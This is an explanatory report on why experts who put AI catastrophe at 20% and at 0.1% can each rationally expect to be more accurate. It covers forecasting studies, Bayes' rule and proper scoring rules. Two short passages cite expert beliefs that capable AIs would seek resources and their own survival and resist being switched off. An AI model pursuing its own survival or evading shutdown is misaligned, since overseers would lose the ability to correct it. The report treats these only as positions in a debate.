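# Epistemic immodesty and the expert split over AI catastrophe: why each rational camp expects its own credences to be the most accurate

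## The expert split over AI catastrophe and the terms needed to discuss it

Experts disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe for humanity this century. Some put the chance at one in five or higher, others at one in a thousand or lower. According to a result in formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief using probability theory, anyone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability expects them to be more accurate than any specific alternative, under standard measures of accuracy. Philosophers call this property immodesty, without implying arrogance. An expert who thinks catastrophe fairly likely and one who thinks it very unlikely can both have this property, and each then expects to be more accurate than the other.

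In this report, "the concerned camp" means experts with a substantial degree of belief that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and "the sceptical camp" means experts with a very low one.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, 11 from each camp, work together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents had to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

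The researchers took the sceptics from an earlier forecasting tournament, choosing people who had put the chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 below 1% and had argued well for it. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. Only two were experts in a relevant domain, so the term "expert" fits this group somewhat loosely. For the concerned group, the researchers sought people likely to put the chance above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the field.

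Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps world population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this may be humanity's most important century, along with other material on AI risk. Most of the debate then took place on a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

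Each side treated the outcome it expected as the default. The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real cases to support them. The concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They argued that progress is fast and that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue human aims. They also expected AIs with quite different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

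At the end, participants wrote down the best arguments for both positions, and each side's account of the opposing arguments matched what its opponents had written. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding does not explain the dispute. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them.

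The forecasts, meanwhile, had hardly moved:

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptical, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Argument does not fully explain even the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to respond. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, while another increase only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean forecast fell while their median rose, so the group did not clearly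 move in either direction.

The camps agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought AI would very likely outdo humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would lead to at least one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned participants placed most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it across the centuries. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

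The two camps still disagree when the question doesn't depend on whether a few people in remote places would survive. Their median probabilities for an AI-caused disaster before 2100 that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%.

### The tournament before it

The sceptics had come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute also ran, from June to October 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, by the institute, describes a four-stage contest in which 169 superforecasters and experts could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants forecast dangers from nuclear weapons, disease and AI, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions.

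In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. The experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. In the collaboration a year later, the starting medians differed by a factor of 250. The two projects asked about slightly different events, but most of the difference must come from recruitment, because the tournament took experts and superforecasters whatever their views, while the collaboration chose people whose views were far apart.

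The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even with money on offer for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that four months of discussion without movement would be puzzling if participants were weighing clues about the distant future as probability theory prescribes. It is less puzzling, they argue, if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no event will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only at long range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

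If this diagnosis is correct, at least some members of the camps are not being rational, and the philosophical puzzle about two rational camps does not describe them. The evidence for the diagnosis is suggestive at best. Someone who thinks the danger begins with machines that do not yet exist should make ordinary forecasts about the next few years and alarming ones about the next eighty. Short-range results also don't show that either group is worse at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Misjudging what others think is harder to explain away, because it is plainly an error.

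### Whether experts at large form two camps

Neither project can show that they do. Researchers who invite people from below 1% and from above 10% will end up with two groups, whatever opinion looks like in between. Even so, the groups in the collaboration began only one percentage point apart at their closest, with the most worried sceptic at 3% and the least worried concerned participant at 4%. Forecasts within the sceptical group ranged from 3% down to one in a billion, a far larger ratio than that between the two groups' medians.

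The tournament's participants were also selected, though less deliberately. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that did not recruit participants by opinion. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Two thirds were academics, and about one in eleven worked on AI safety. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Those who thought future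 AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who thought advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field calls these outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

These beliefs can cluster without the people who hold them forming separate groups, just as height and weight are correlated without people dividing into one tall, heavy group and one short, light group. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both views. Field did not ask for probabilities, so we can't sort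 the 111 respondents into a camp at 20% and a camp at 0.1%. As Field acknowledges, people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

Field also found that respondents who knew less about the ideas of AI safety tended to worry less, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. This is plausible for some sceptics, since 63% of the sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence. However, the correlation between knowing that concept and thinking the risks overstated is weak (−0.23). Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who spent about 80 hours on the arguments and still put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%. Field tried to inform respondents by having them read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, but their answers barely changed.

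Larger surveys suggest a wide spread of estimates. Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey of thousands of AI researchers gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, and that estimates among well-known names range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's effective zero. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives a different impression. It describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers expressed a fear of existential catastrophe, fewer than mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%). But that question didn't measure how likely researchers think catastrophe is. A researcher who gives it a 10% chance may still name misinformation as the greatest worry because it is already happening.

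The two camps are therefore best seen as the ends of a wide range of opinion, with many people in the middle. The puzzle about immodesty still arises, because it requires only two people who disagree.

### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. A forecaster who sincerely reports a 20% chance of catastrophe has a credence of 0.20 in it. The credences people report can depend heavily on how they are asked. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds instead of percentages gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. When readers pointed this out in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one of the institute's employees replied that practised forecasters, and experts with settled views, were probably less easily swayed.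 That is likely, but nobody in the exchange could estimate how much less.

Two invented experts with definite credences make the philosophical question easier to discuss. The concerned expert has a credence of 0.20 in an AI-caused catastrophe this century, and the sceptical expert has a credence of 0.001. These credences are near the medians of the 2023 groups.

Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. No credence may be below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible events will happen must equal the sum of the credences in each. Since catastrophe will either happen or not, the concerned expert must have a credence of 0.80 that it won't, and the sceptical expert 0.999. Someone with a credence of 0.20 in catastrophe and 0.90 in no catastrophe would be incoherent. Both invented experts are coherent despite their disagreement, because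 coherence restricts how a person's credences fit together without determining which ones to start with.

Probability theory also supplies a rule for learning. A person's prior is the credence held before taking in the evidence under discussion. Write H for the hypothesis that a catastrophe will come, E for the new evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of that evidence supposing the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then gives the new credence:

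P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose a laboratory produces a worrying result, and both experts agree that such a result had a probability of 0.8 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it is not. For the concerned expert, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, the denominator is 0.16 + (0.2 × 0.80) = 0.32, and the new credence is 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.50. For the sceptical expert, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, the denominator is 0.0008 + (0.2 × 0.999) = 0.2006, and the new credence is about 0.004.

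Both experts have become more worried, and each one's odds of catastrophe (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) have quadrupled. Yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 50, and neither has made a mistake. To move the sceptical expert from 0.001 to 0.20, evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Laboratory results are rarely that strong, and arguments on a forum are that strong even less often.

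The arithmetic weakens Karger and colleagues' diagnosis. If participants already knew most of the arguments, or would have expected to hear them whichever camp was right, they should change their credences little under Bayes' rule, and priors that start far apart will stay far apart. Both sides could therefore be rational and still fail to converge, though their failure to converge doesn't show that they are rational. Real experts may also disagree about the probabilities that the invented pair share. In the adversarial collaboration, ten participants thought explosive economic growth would make catastrophe more likely, while eight thought it would make it less likely.

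Suppose the two invented experts are rational. Their credences are coherent, they have followed Bayes' rule, and neither has ignored anything. The concerned expert will turn out to be closer to the truth if a catastrophe happens this century, and the sceptical expert will if it doesn't. Because each is immodest, each expects their own credences to be more accurate than the other's. If they compare notes and neither can fault the other's reasoning, has either learned anything about who is right?

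## Why a coherent credence expects to be the most accurate

Each expert expects to be more accurate than the other because each uses their own credences to estimate how accurate everyone will be. The result also depends on how they measure accuracy, and philosophers still argue about which measures are acceptable.

### Lewis and the methods that recommend themselves

The term "immodest" comes from David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). Lewis imagined someone choosing an inductive method, a systematic way of deciding from the evidence how strongly to believe each hypothesis. She wants the most accurate method, but she can't check which one that is without already knowing the truth. She can only estimate which is most accurate, and she needs an inductive method to make the estimate. Lewis compared her to a shopper reading consumer magazines that rank each other as well as toasters.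 The shopper can't use the rankings until she has decided which magazine to believe.

Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. An immodest method can still be unreliable, as when a crystal-gazer trusts crystal-gazing because he saw in the ball that it is reliable. But a lack of immodesty is a good reason to distrust a method. If a magazine ranks a competitor above itself, a reader who trusts it should switch to the competitor, and she may have to switch again if the competitor recommends a third. Lewis concluded that nobody can stably trust a method unless it is immodest.

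He then asked how many of the λ-methods described by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pass the test. Suppose things come in k kinds, and someone has examined s things, of which sᵢ belong to kind i. A λ-method gives the next thing a probability of (sᵢ + λ/k) ÷ (s + λ) of belonging to kind i, as if she had added λ imaginary things, spread evenly over the kinds, to her sample. The higher λ is, the more cautiously the method learns. After seven red balls in ten draws from an urn with two colours, the probability that the next ball is red is 0.70 with λ = 0, 0.60 with λ = 10, and about 0.50 with a very large λ.

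Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimates of how common each kind is. He proved that, for any given sample, exactly one λ-method is immodest. But when the sample is empty or contains only one kind, that method is λ = 0, and a person who follows it becomes certain, after seeing a single red ball, that the next will be red too. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable. He kept the demand for immodesty and preferred to give up the measure of accuracy. Later philosophers have similarly let their judgement of which credences are reasonable decide how to measure accuracy.

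In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), Stephen Spielman replied that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations. He argued that someone estimating a method's accuracy should ignore how it would perform in circumstances her evidence already rules out. Every λ-method is then immodest on any evidence, and Spielman concluded that Lewis's test was useless for choosing among them. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis credited Spielman with the proof and presented the change as a remedy for the trouble with λ = 0. He still held that immodesty seems to be a condition of stable trust.

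The two experts are in the position that Spielman described. Both pass the test, so it can't choose between them.

### Scoring a credence

Modern versions of the idea drop Carnap's methods and apply to credences directly. They use a scoring rule, a function that measures how far a credence is from the truth. Economists use such rules to design incentives. As Joyce explains in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), an employer could dock a weather forecaster's pay according to how inaccurate each forecast was, and would want a rule under which the forecaster does best by reporting what she thinks. Joyce and other philosophers use the same rules to evaluate the beliefs themselves.

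The Brier score is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, so a lower score means greater accuracy. If someone has a credence of q in catastrophe, her score is (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't.

Now take a person whose own credence is p, and ask what score she expects for a credence of q. She thinks there is a probability p that the score will be (1 − q)² and a probability 1 − p that it will be q². Her expectation is therefore:

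p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The last step adds and subtracts p². The first term of the result, p(1 − p), doesn't contain q. It comes from her own uncertainty, and she expects it to be part of everyone's penalty, whatever their credence. The second term is the extra penalty she expects for any credence that differs from hers. It is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. She therefore expects her own credence to score better than any other.

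A scoring rule with this feature is called strictly proper. Let S(1, q) be the score of credence q in a truth and S(0, q) its score in a falsehood. The rule is strictly proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, the expected score p × S(1, q) + (1 − p) × S(0, q) is lowest only at q = p.

The Brier score gives the two experts these results:

| Credence in catastrophe | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Concerned expert expects | Sceptical expert expects |
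|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, 0.20 | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.041 |
| Sceptical, 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 0.200 | 0.001 |

The concerned expert expects a score of 0.160 for herself and 0.200 for the sceptic. The sceptic expects 0.001 for himself and 0.041 for her. Each expects to win by about 0.040, because the expected margin, (p − q)², is the same whichever of the two credences is p. The sceptic expects a much better score for himself than the concerned expert expects for herself, but only because he is closer to certain about what will happen.

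The equal margins are a peculiarity of the Brier score. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the credence a person gave to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. Under this rule the concerned expert expects to win by about 0.88 and the sceptic by about 0.22. If a catastrophe happens, which the concerned expert thinks has one chance in five, the sceptic's credence of 0.001 scores 6.9 and her own credence of 0.20 scores 1.6. If there is no catastrophe, the sceptic beats her by only 0.22. Both would expect to win under any strictly proper rule, but the size of the expected win depends on the rule, so little can be inferred from it.

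There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. In 1989 Mark Schervish proved a theorem that describes all those that score each proposition separately and by the same standard, and it helps explain what they have in common. Suppose a person with credence b considers raising it very slightly. Her score will improve if the proposition is true and get worse if it is false. Under a strictly proper rule, the improvement multiplied by b equals the loss multiplied by 1 − b, so she has no reason to move in either direction. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) extends Schervish's result from credences to estimates of quantities in general, which would include an expert's estimate of a date or a death toll.

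### What goes wrong with straight distance

If inaccuracy is measured by the plain distance between a credence and the truth value, without squaring it, a person can expect a different credence to be more accurate than her own. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) show this for a credence of 0.6 in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. If she has a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads, and knows that the coin has a 60% chance of doing so, the distance she expects for her own credence is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. For a credence of 0.65 she expects a smaller distance, 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.47. The expected distance is smaller still at 0.70, and smallest at 1, where it is 0.40.

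By this measure, a person who knows the coin's bias should expect to become more accurate by being certain of heads. Raising her credence by a hundredth gains a hundredth if the coin lands heads and loses a hundredth if it lands tails, and she thinks heads more likely. The same reasoning applies at every step up to 1. If she thought heads less likely than tails, it would lead her down to 0. Under the Brier score, as she approaches 1, the gain from each further step shrinks and the possible loss grows. Weighted by their probabilities, the two balance at 0.6.

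Strictly proper rules also support a general argument for coherence. Predd and colleagues prove that, under any continuous rule of this kind, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that scores better whatever happens, while no coherent set has such a rival. For example, someone with a credence of 0.20 in catastrophe and 0.90 in no catastrophe gets a total Brier score across the two propositions of 1.45 if catastrophe happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.15 and 0.85 would have scored better, at 1.445 and 0.045. The theorem gives neither of the two experts a reason to change their credences, since both are coherent and each will score better than the other in one of the two outcomes.

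### The case for strictly proper rules

If straight distance were an acceptable measure of accuracy, coherent people would often expect other credences to be more accurate than their own. The claim that both experts are immodest therefore requires a reason to exclude that measure.

Joyce offers an argument for strictly proper measures of accuracy, adapted from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A person whose credences lead her to expect other credences to be more accurate has a reason not to rely on her own. Joyce likens this to believing "X, but I don't believe X." An acceptable measure should not put a person in that position when her credences are clearly the rational ones to have. But any coherent credences could be clearly rational, because a person might know that the objective chances have those values and know nothing else relevant, and her credences should then match the chances. An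 acceptable measure must therefore make all coherent credences immodest, and only a strictly proper measure does.

The claim about chances is one weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports Alan Hájek's objection that some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves, may not have objective chances. It is also unclear whether an AI catastrophe has one. This matters less if the measure treats all propositions alike, because Joyce then needs only one proposition for which 0.20 is the right credence, such as that a random draw from an urn of five balls will pick the only marked one.

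A second, narrower gap is that Joyce's reasoning shows most directly that a person shouldn't expect a rival to do better than she will, and less clearly why she may not expect a tie. *Strict Propriety is Weak* (Campbell-Moore and Levinstein 2021) closes this gap by also assuming that moving a credence closer to the truth always improves its score, and that the total score is the sum of the scores for each proposition. Pruss (2022), who finds strict propriety harder to argue for than the version that allows ties, calls this a clever move.

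Suppose someone with credence p expected a higher credence q to do exactly as well as her own, and nothing to do better. Then she would expect q to do at least as well as any credence r between them. If her credence then rose to r, she would expect q to do better than r, because higher credences do better when the proposition is true and she now thinks it more likely to be true. But the measure is supposed to rule out expecting another credence to do better than one's own. The same reasoning excludes a tie with a lower credence.

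The argument is partly circular. Philosophers choose strictly proper rules because other rules would make rational people modest, and then use those rules to show that rational people are immodest. Anyone who adopts the Brier score for Joyce's reason therefore cannot present the derivation above as independent evidence that people should expect to be the most accurate. But the argument starts from something that most people accept on other grounds, that 0.6 is the right credence to have about the coin. A measure by which certainty looks better than 0.6 is a poor guide to what we want from credences about coins, and it would be odd to use it for catastrophes.

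Richard Pettigrew has tried to avoid the circle by starting from calibration. A person is well calibrated if 80% of the propositions to which she gives a credence of 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other number. Levinstein's *Accuracy Uncomposed* (2017) describes the version in Pettigrew's 2016 book. To measure someone's inaccuracy, Pettigrew first replaces each of her credences with the proportion of truths among the propositions to which she gave that credence. Her inaccuracy is then a weighted sum of the distance from her credences to these corrected ones and the distance from the corrected ones to the truth. Together with some less controversial assumptions, this definition leaves only strictly proper measures.

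Levinstein objects that the corrected credences are often a strange standard of comparison. If a forecaster gives rain a credence very close to 0.6 on each of a thousand days, never using exactly the same number twice, and it rains on 60% of them, she seems well calibrated. But each of her credences applies to only one day, so each corrected credence is 1 or 0, and she counts as badly calibrated under Pettigrew's definition. Levinstein adds that Pettigrew is supposed to hold that accuracy is the only thing of final value in a belief, yet here he counts calibration as a second thing worth having.

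Pettigrew and Robert Williams later proposed a simpler test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. If a person must give the same credence to every proposition in a set, her most accurate choice should be the proportion that are true, such as 2/3 when two out of three are true. The Brier score passes this test, but straight distance fails it because the total distance for a credence of c in this example is 2(1 − c) + c = 2 − c, which is lowest at c = 1.

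This test avoids the forecaster problem, but it is close to the disputed premise. If a proportion p of the propositions are true, the average score of a single credence c in all of them is p × S(1, c) + (1 − p) × S(0, c). The definition of strict propriety uses the same formula, with p as a credence instead of a frequency. Someone who doubts that 0.6 should be the best credence given a 60% chance can just as easily doubt that it is the best when 60% of the propositions are true. The test is still useful because some people will find the premise more obvious in this form.

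### Defenders of other measures

Patrick Maher thinks straight distance is a natural measure. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2002), he asks how far a student who scores 92, 98 and 97 out of 100 on three exams has fallen short of full marks. The natural answer is to add the shortfalls without squaring them, which gives 8 + 2 + 3 = 13 points. Maher was replying to Joyce's 1998 argument, which excluded straight distance on the ground that if a change of credence doesn't improve accuracy, going further in the same direction shouldn't either. Maher showed that straight distance satisfies this principle. Joyce has since accepted that not all of his 1998 conditions were well justified.

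The exam example is not very persuasive, though, because a mark is not an estimate of anything uncertain. Levinstein describes a harder case for Maher. An urn holds a red, a green and a white ball, and one is about to be drawn. Alice has a credence of 1/3 in each colour. Bob has a credence of 0 in each, so he is certain of each colour that it won't be drawn. Whatever the colour, Alice's total distance from the truth is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, and Bob's is 1. By straight distance Bob is sure to be more accurate than Alice, although his opinions can't all be true and hers are the ones that fit the set-up. Maher could accept this, because he doubts that we need to value closeness to the truth at all. On his view, we care about accepting true propositions and avoiding false ones, and credences help us decide which to accept. That would remove the problem, but only by giving up on measuring the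 accuracy of credences.

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard raise a more general objection in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*. Teachers who care about accuracy mark tests in different ways. Some subtract points for wrong answers to discourage guessing, which makes sense when training doctors, and others don't. Similarly, one could score credences by raising the distance from the truth to the power 3/2, which they call a liberal rule, or to the power 3, which they call a conservative one. Both rules give a perfect score for certainty in a truth and a better score whenever a credence moves closer to the truth. But neither is strictly proper, because a person who knows that something has a 70% chance expects the best score from a credence of about 0.84 under the liberal rule and about 0.60 under the conservative one. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue that caring about accuracy doesn't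 by itself exclude either rule, and that Joyce excludes them only by also valuing something else, such as coherence or trust in oneself.

This seems right as a criticism of philosophers who say that accuracy is the only thing of value in a belief. It is less of a problem for those who are willing to use facts about rational credence to decide how accuracy should work. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also appeal to intuition. Suppose three events all happen, and one forecaster had given them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while another had given them 1, 1 and 0.1. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would rather listen to the second, but the first does better on the Brier score, with a total penalty of 0.77 to the second's 0.81. This counts more against the Brier score than against strict propriety. Joyce's list of strictly proper rules includes the spherical score, which divides a person's credence q in what happened by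 √(q² + (1 − q)²) and subtracts the result from 1. On that score the second forecaster does better, with a total penalty of about 0.89 to the first's 0.91.

Philosophers who study truthlikeness, the degree to which a false theory comes close to the truth, share a principle about closeness. Oddie (2016) argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that this principle is incompatible with propriety. The conflict could matter for a question with many possible answers, such as how many people a disaster will kill, where some wrong answers are nearer the truth than others. The question of whether catastrophe happens has only one wrong answer, so no wrong answer can be nearer the truth than another.

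### Guessing instead of scoring

Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, tries to explain accuracy without a numerical score. On this account, a person's credences are accurate to the extent that they lead her to guess correctly when she has to choose between two propositions and wants only to pick a true one. She should guess the one in which she has the higher credence. A guess counts for or against her only when exactly one of the propositions is true.

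If someone asks the two experts whether there will be a catastrophe, both will guess that there won't, so neither expects to do better than the other. Their guesses differ only when they must choose between catastrophe and another event whose probability lies between their credences. Suppose they must guess which is more likely, a catastrophe this century or a fair ten-sided die landing on seven. The concerned expert should guess catastrophe, because her credence of 0.20 is more than 0.10, and the sceptic should guess the die, because his is less. Treating the two events as independent, she thinks there is an 18% chance that only the catastrophe will happen, making her right and him wrong, and an 8% chance of the reverse. He puts those chances at about 0.1% and 10%, so each again expects to do better than the other.

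To be fully immodest, a person must expect to do better with her own credences than with any alternative, even one that differs from hers by a tiny amount. Horowitz's argument for this assumes that the person has credences in a very rich set of propositions, so that one always falls between her credence and the alternative. She suggests that rational people might meet this condition by allowing for coins of every possible bias. Horowitz calls the assumption controversial, and the result fails without it. If a person had only a credence of 0.8 in one proposition, and her credence in the other were a number picked at random, she would expect to guess correctly 68% of the time on questions that count. With a credence of 0.9 she would expect 73%.

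The two experts need only a weaker assumption. For each to expect to be more accurate than the other, they need just one proposition with a credence between 0.001 and 0.20, such as that a fair die will land on six. So if their credences are exact, the guessing argument needs weaker assumptions to show that each expects to beat the other than to establish immodesty in general.

### The two experts under other measures

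The choice of accuracy measure can change who expects to score better. The table gives the score each expert expects for themselves and for the other. Each row uses a different scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | Concerned expert expects: herself / sceptic | Sceptic expects: himself / concerned expert |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.160 / 0.200 | 0.001 / 0.041 |
| Logarithmic | 0.500 / 1.382 | 0.008 / 0.225 |
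| Distance to the power 3 | 0.109 / 0.199 | 0.001 / 0.009 |
| Distance to the power 3/2 | 0.215 / 0.200 | 0.001 / 0.090 |
| Straight distance | 0.320 / 0.201 | 0.002 / 0.201 |

Under straight distance, the concerned expert expects the sceptic to be more accurate than she is, and he agrees. The same happens when the distance is raised to the power 3/2. Her credence in catastrophe is 0.20, and she would expect the same for any other event she gave one chance in five, so the result reflects nothing about AI. Straight distance favours numbers near 0 for anything a person thinks less likely than not. If she accepted it as her measure of accuracy, she would have a reason to lower her credence to 0 without learning anything new about the danger.

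With the power 3, both experts still expect to beat each other, but neither is immodest. She would expect a better score from a credence of 0.33 than from her own, and he would expect a better score from a credence of about 0.03. So each can expect to beat the other even when the measure isn't strictly proper, but this doesn't hold under every measure that gives better scores for being closer to the truth.

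Gibbard's own argument for immodesty, which Horowitz recounts, doesn't need a measure of accuracy. He imagines a person who will face a long series of bets at different odds and must decide in advance which credences to use for them. She expects to win most by using her own. The two experts face a similar choice if a precaution costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100 in a catastrophe. The concerned expert expects a net gain of 15 from taking it, while the sceptic expects a net loss of 4.9. Each therefore expects to decide better with their own credence than with the other's. Gibbard thought immodesty was about how well credences guide action. If he is right and no measure of accuracy is better justified than the others, each expert can still expect to make better decisions than the other, but neither can infer from this that they will be closer to the truth.

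## What that expectation does and does not claim

The concerned expert expects a better Brier score than the sceptic on average, but she also thinks there is an 80% chance that he will get the better score. Being immodest therefore doesn't commit her to thinking that she will probably score better. She can also defer to people who know more, change her mind, or see some value in a compromise while remaining immodest.

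### Expected advantage and probable advantage

The sceptic beats her by 0.04 if there is no catastrophe, and she beats him by 0.358 if there is one. She thinks a catastrophe is four times less likely than no catastrophe, but her winning margin would be about nine times his. Her expected advantage is 0.2 × 0.358 − 0.8 × 0.04, or about 0.040, and all of it comes from the outcome she thinks unlikely.

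The sceptic is 99.9% sure that he will get the better score, so the two agree that he probably will, and neither would be surprised by a century without a catastrophe.

If someone offered a prize to whichever of them scores better, the concerned expert could raise her chance of winning from 20% to 80% by reporting a credence just below the sceptic's 0.001. A strictly proper rule encourages honesty only if the payment depends on the score itself, and this prize depends only on who scores better.

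Her expected advantage would become a probable one if they gave the same two credences, 0.20 and 0.001, to each of a series of unrelated events. She would get the better total score if more than 10.05% of the events happened, which is the midpoint between their credences. By her own reckoning, she would have a 62% chance of winning over ten such events and a 99% chance over a hundred. But they disagree about only one century, so she has only the expected advantage.

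### Numbers and the people who hold them

An immodest person expects her own credence to be more accurate than any other particular number, but that doesn't mean she expects to be more accurate than people whose credences she doesn't know. *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2023) distinguishes two ways of specifying credences. They can be specified numerically, by listing the numbers, such as 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for snow, or descriptively, by a phrase such as "Joe's credences" that picks them out without giving the numbers.

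Schoenfield (2015), in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy*, had already pointed out that strict propriety covers only credences specified as numbers. A person can expect a perfect score from "credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood" without knowing which credences those are. To work out the expected score of a description, she finds the credences that fit it in each way the world might be and scores them there. She then averages the scores, weighted by how probable she thinks each possibility is.

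Suppose the concerned expert hears of a forecaster who has seen a laboratory's confidential safety tests. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the forecaster's credence in catastrophe is 0.60 and an 80% chance that it is 0.10, and she would adopt whichever it turned out to be. She then expects these Brier scores:

| Credence in catastrophe | Score she expects |
|---|---|
| Her own, 0.20 | 0.160 |
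| 0.60 | 0.320 |
| 0.10 | 0.170 |
| The forecaster's, whichever it is | 0.120 |

She expects 0.60 and 0.10 each to do worse than her own credence. Yet she expects the forecaster, who must hold one of the two, to do better than she will, because she thinks the forecaster is more likely to hold 0.60 if a catastrophe is coming. If she picked 0.60 herself, her choice would not depend on whether one is coming.

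Daoust gives an everyday example in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*. Two people with the same evidence take a test, and one gets 80% while the other gets 90%. The lower scorer learns that the other person has a better way of judging evidence, but not which of his own answers are wrong, so he can go on believing each of them.

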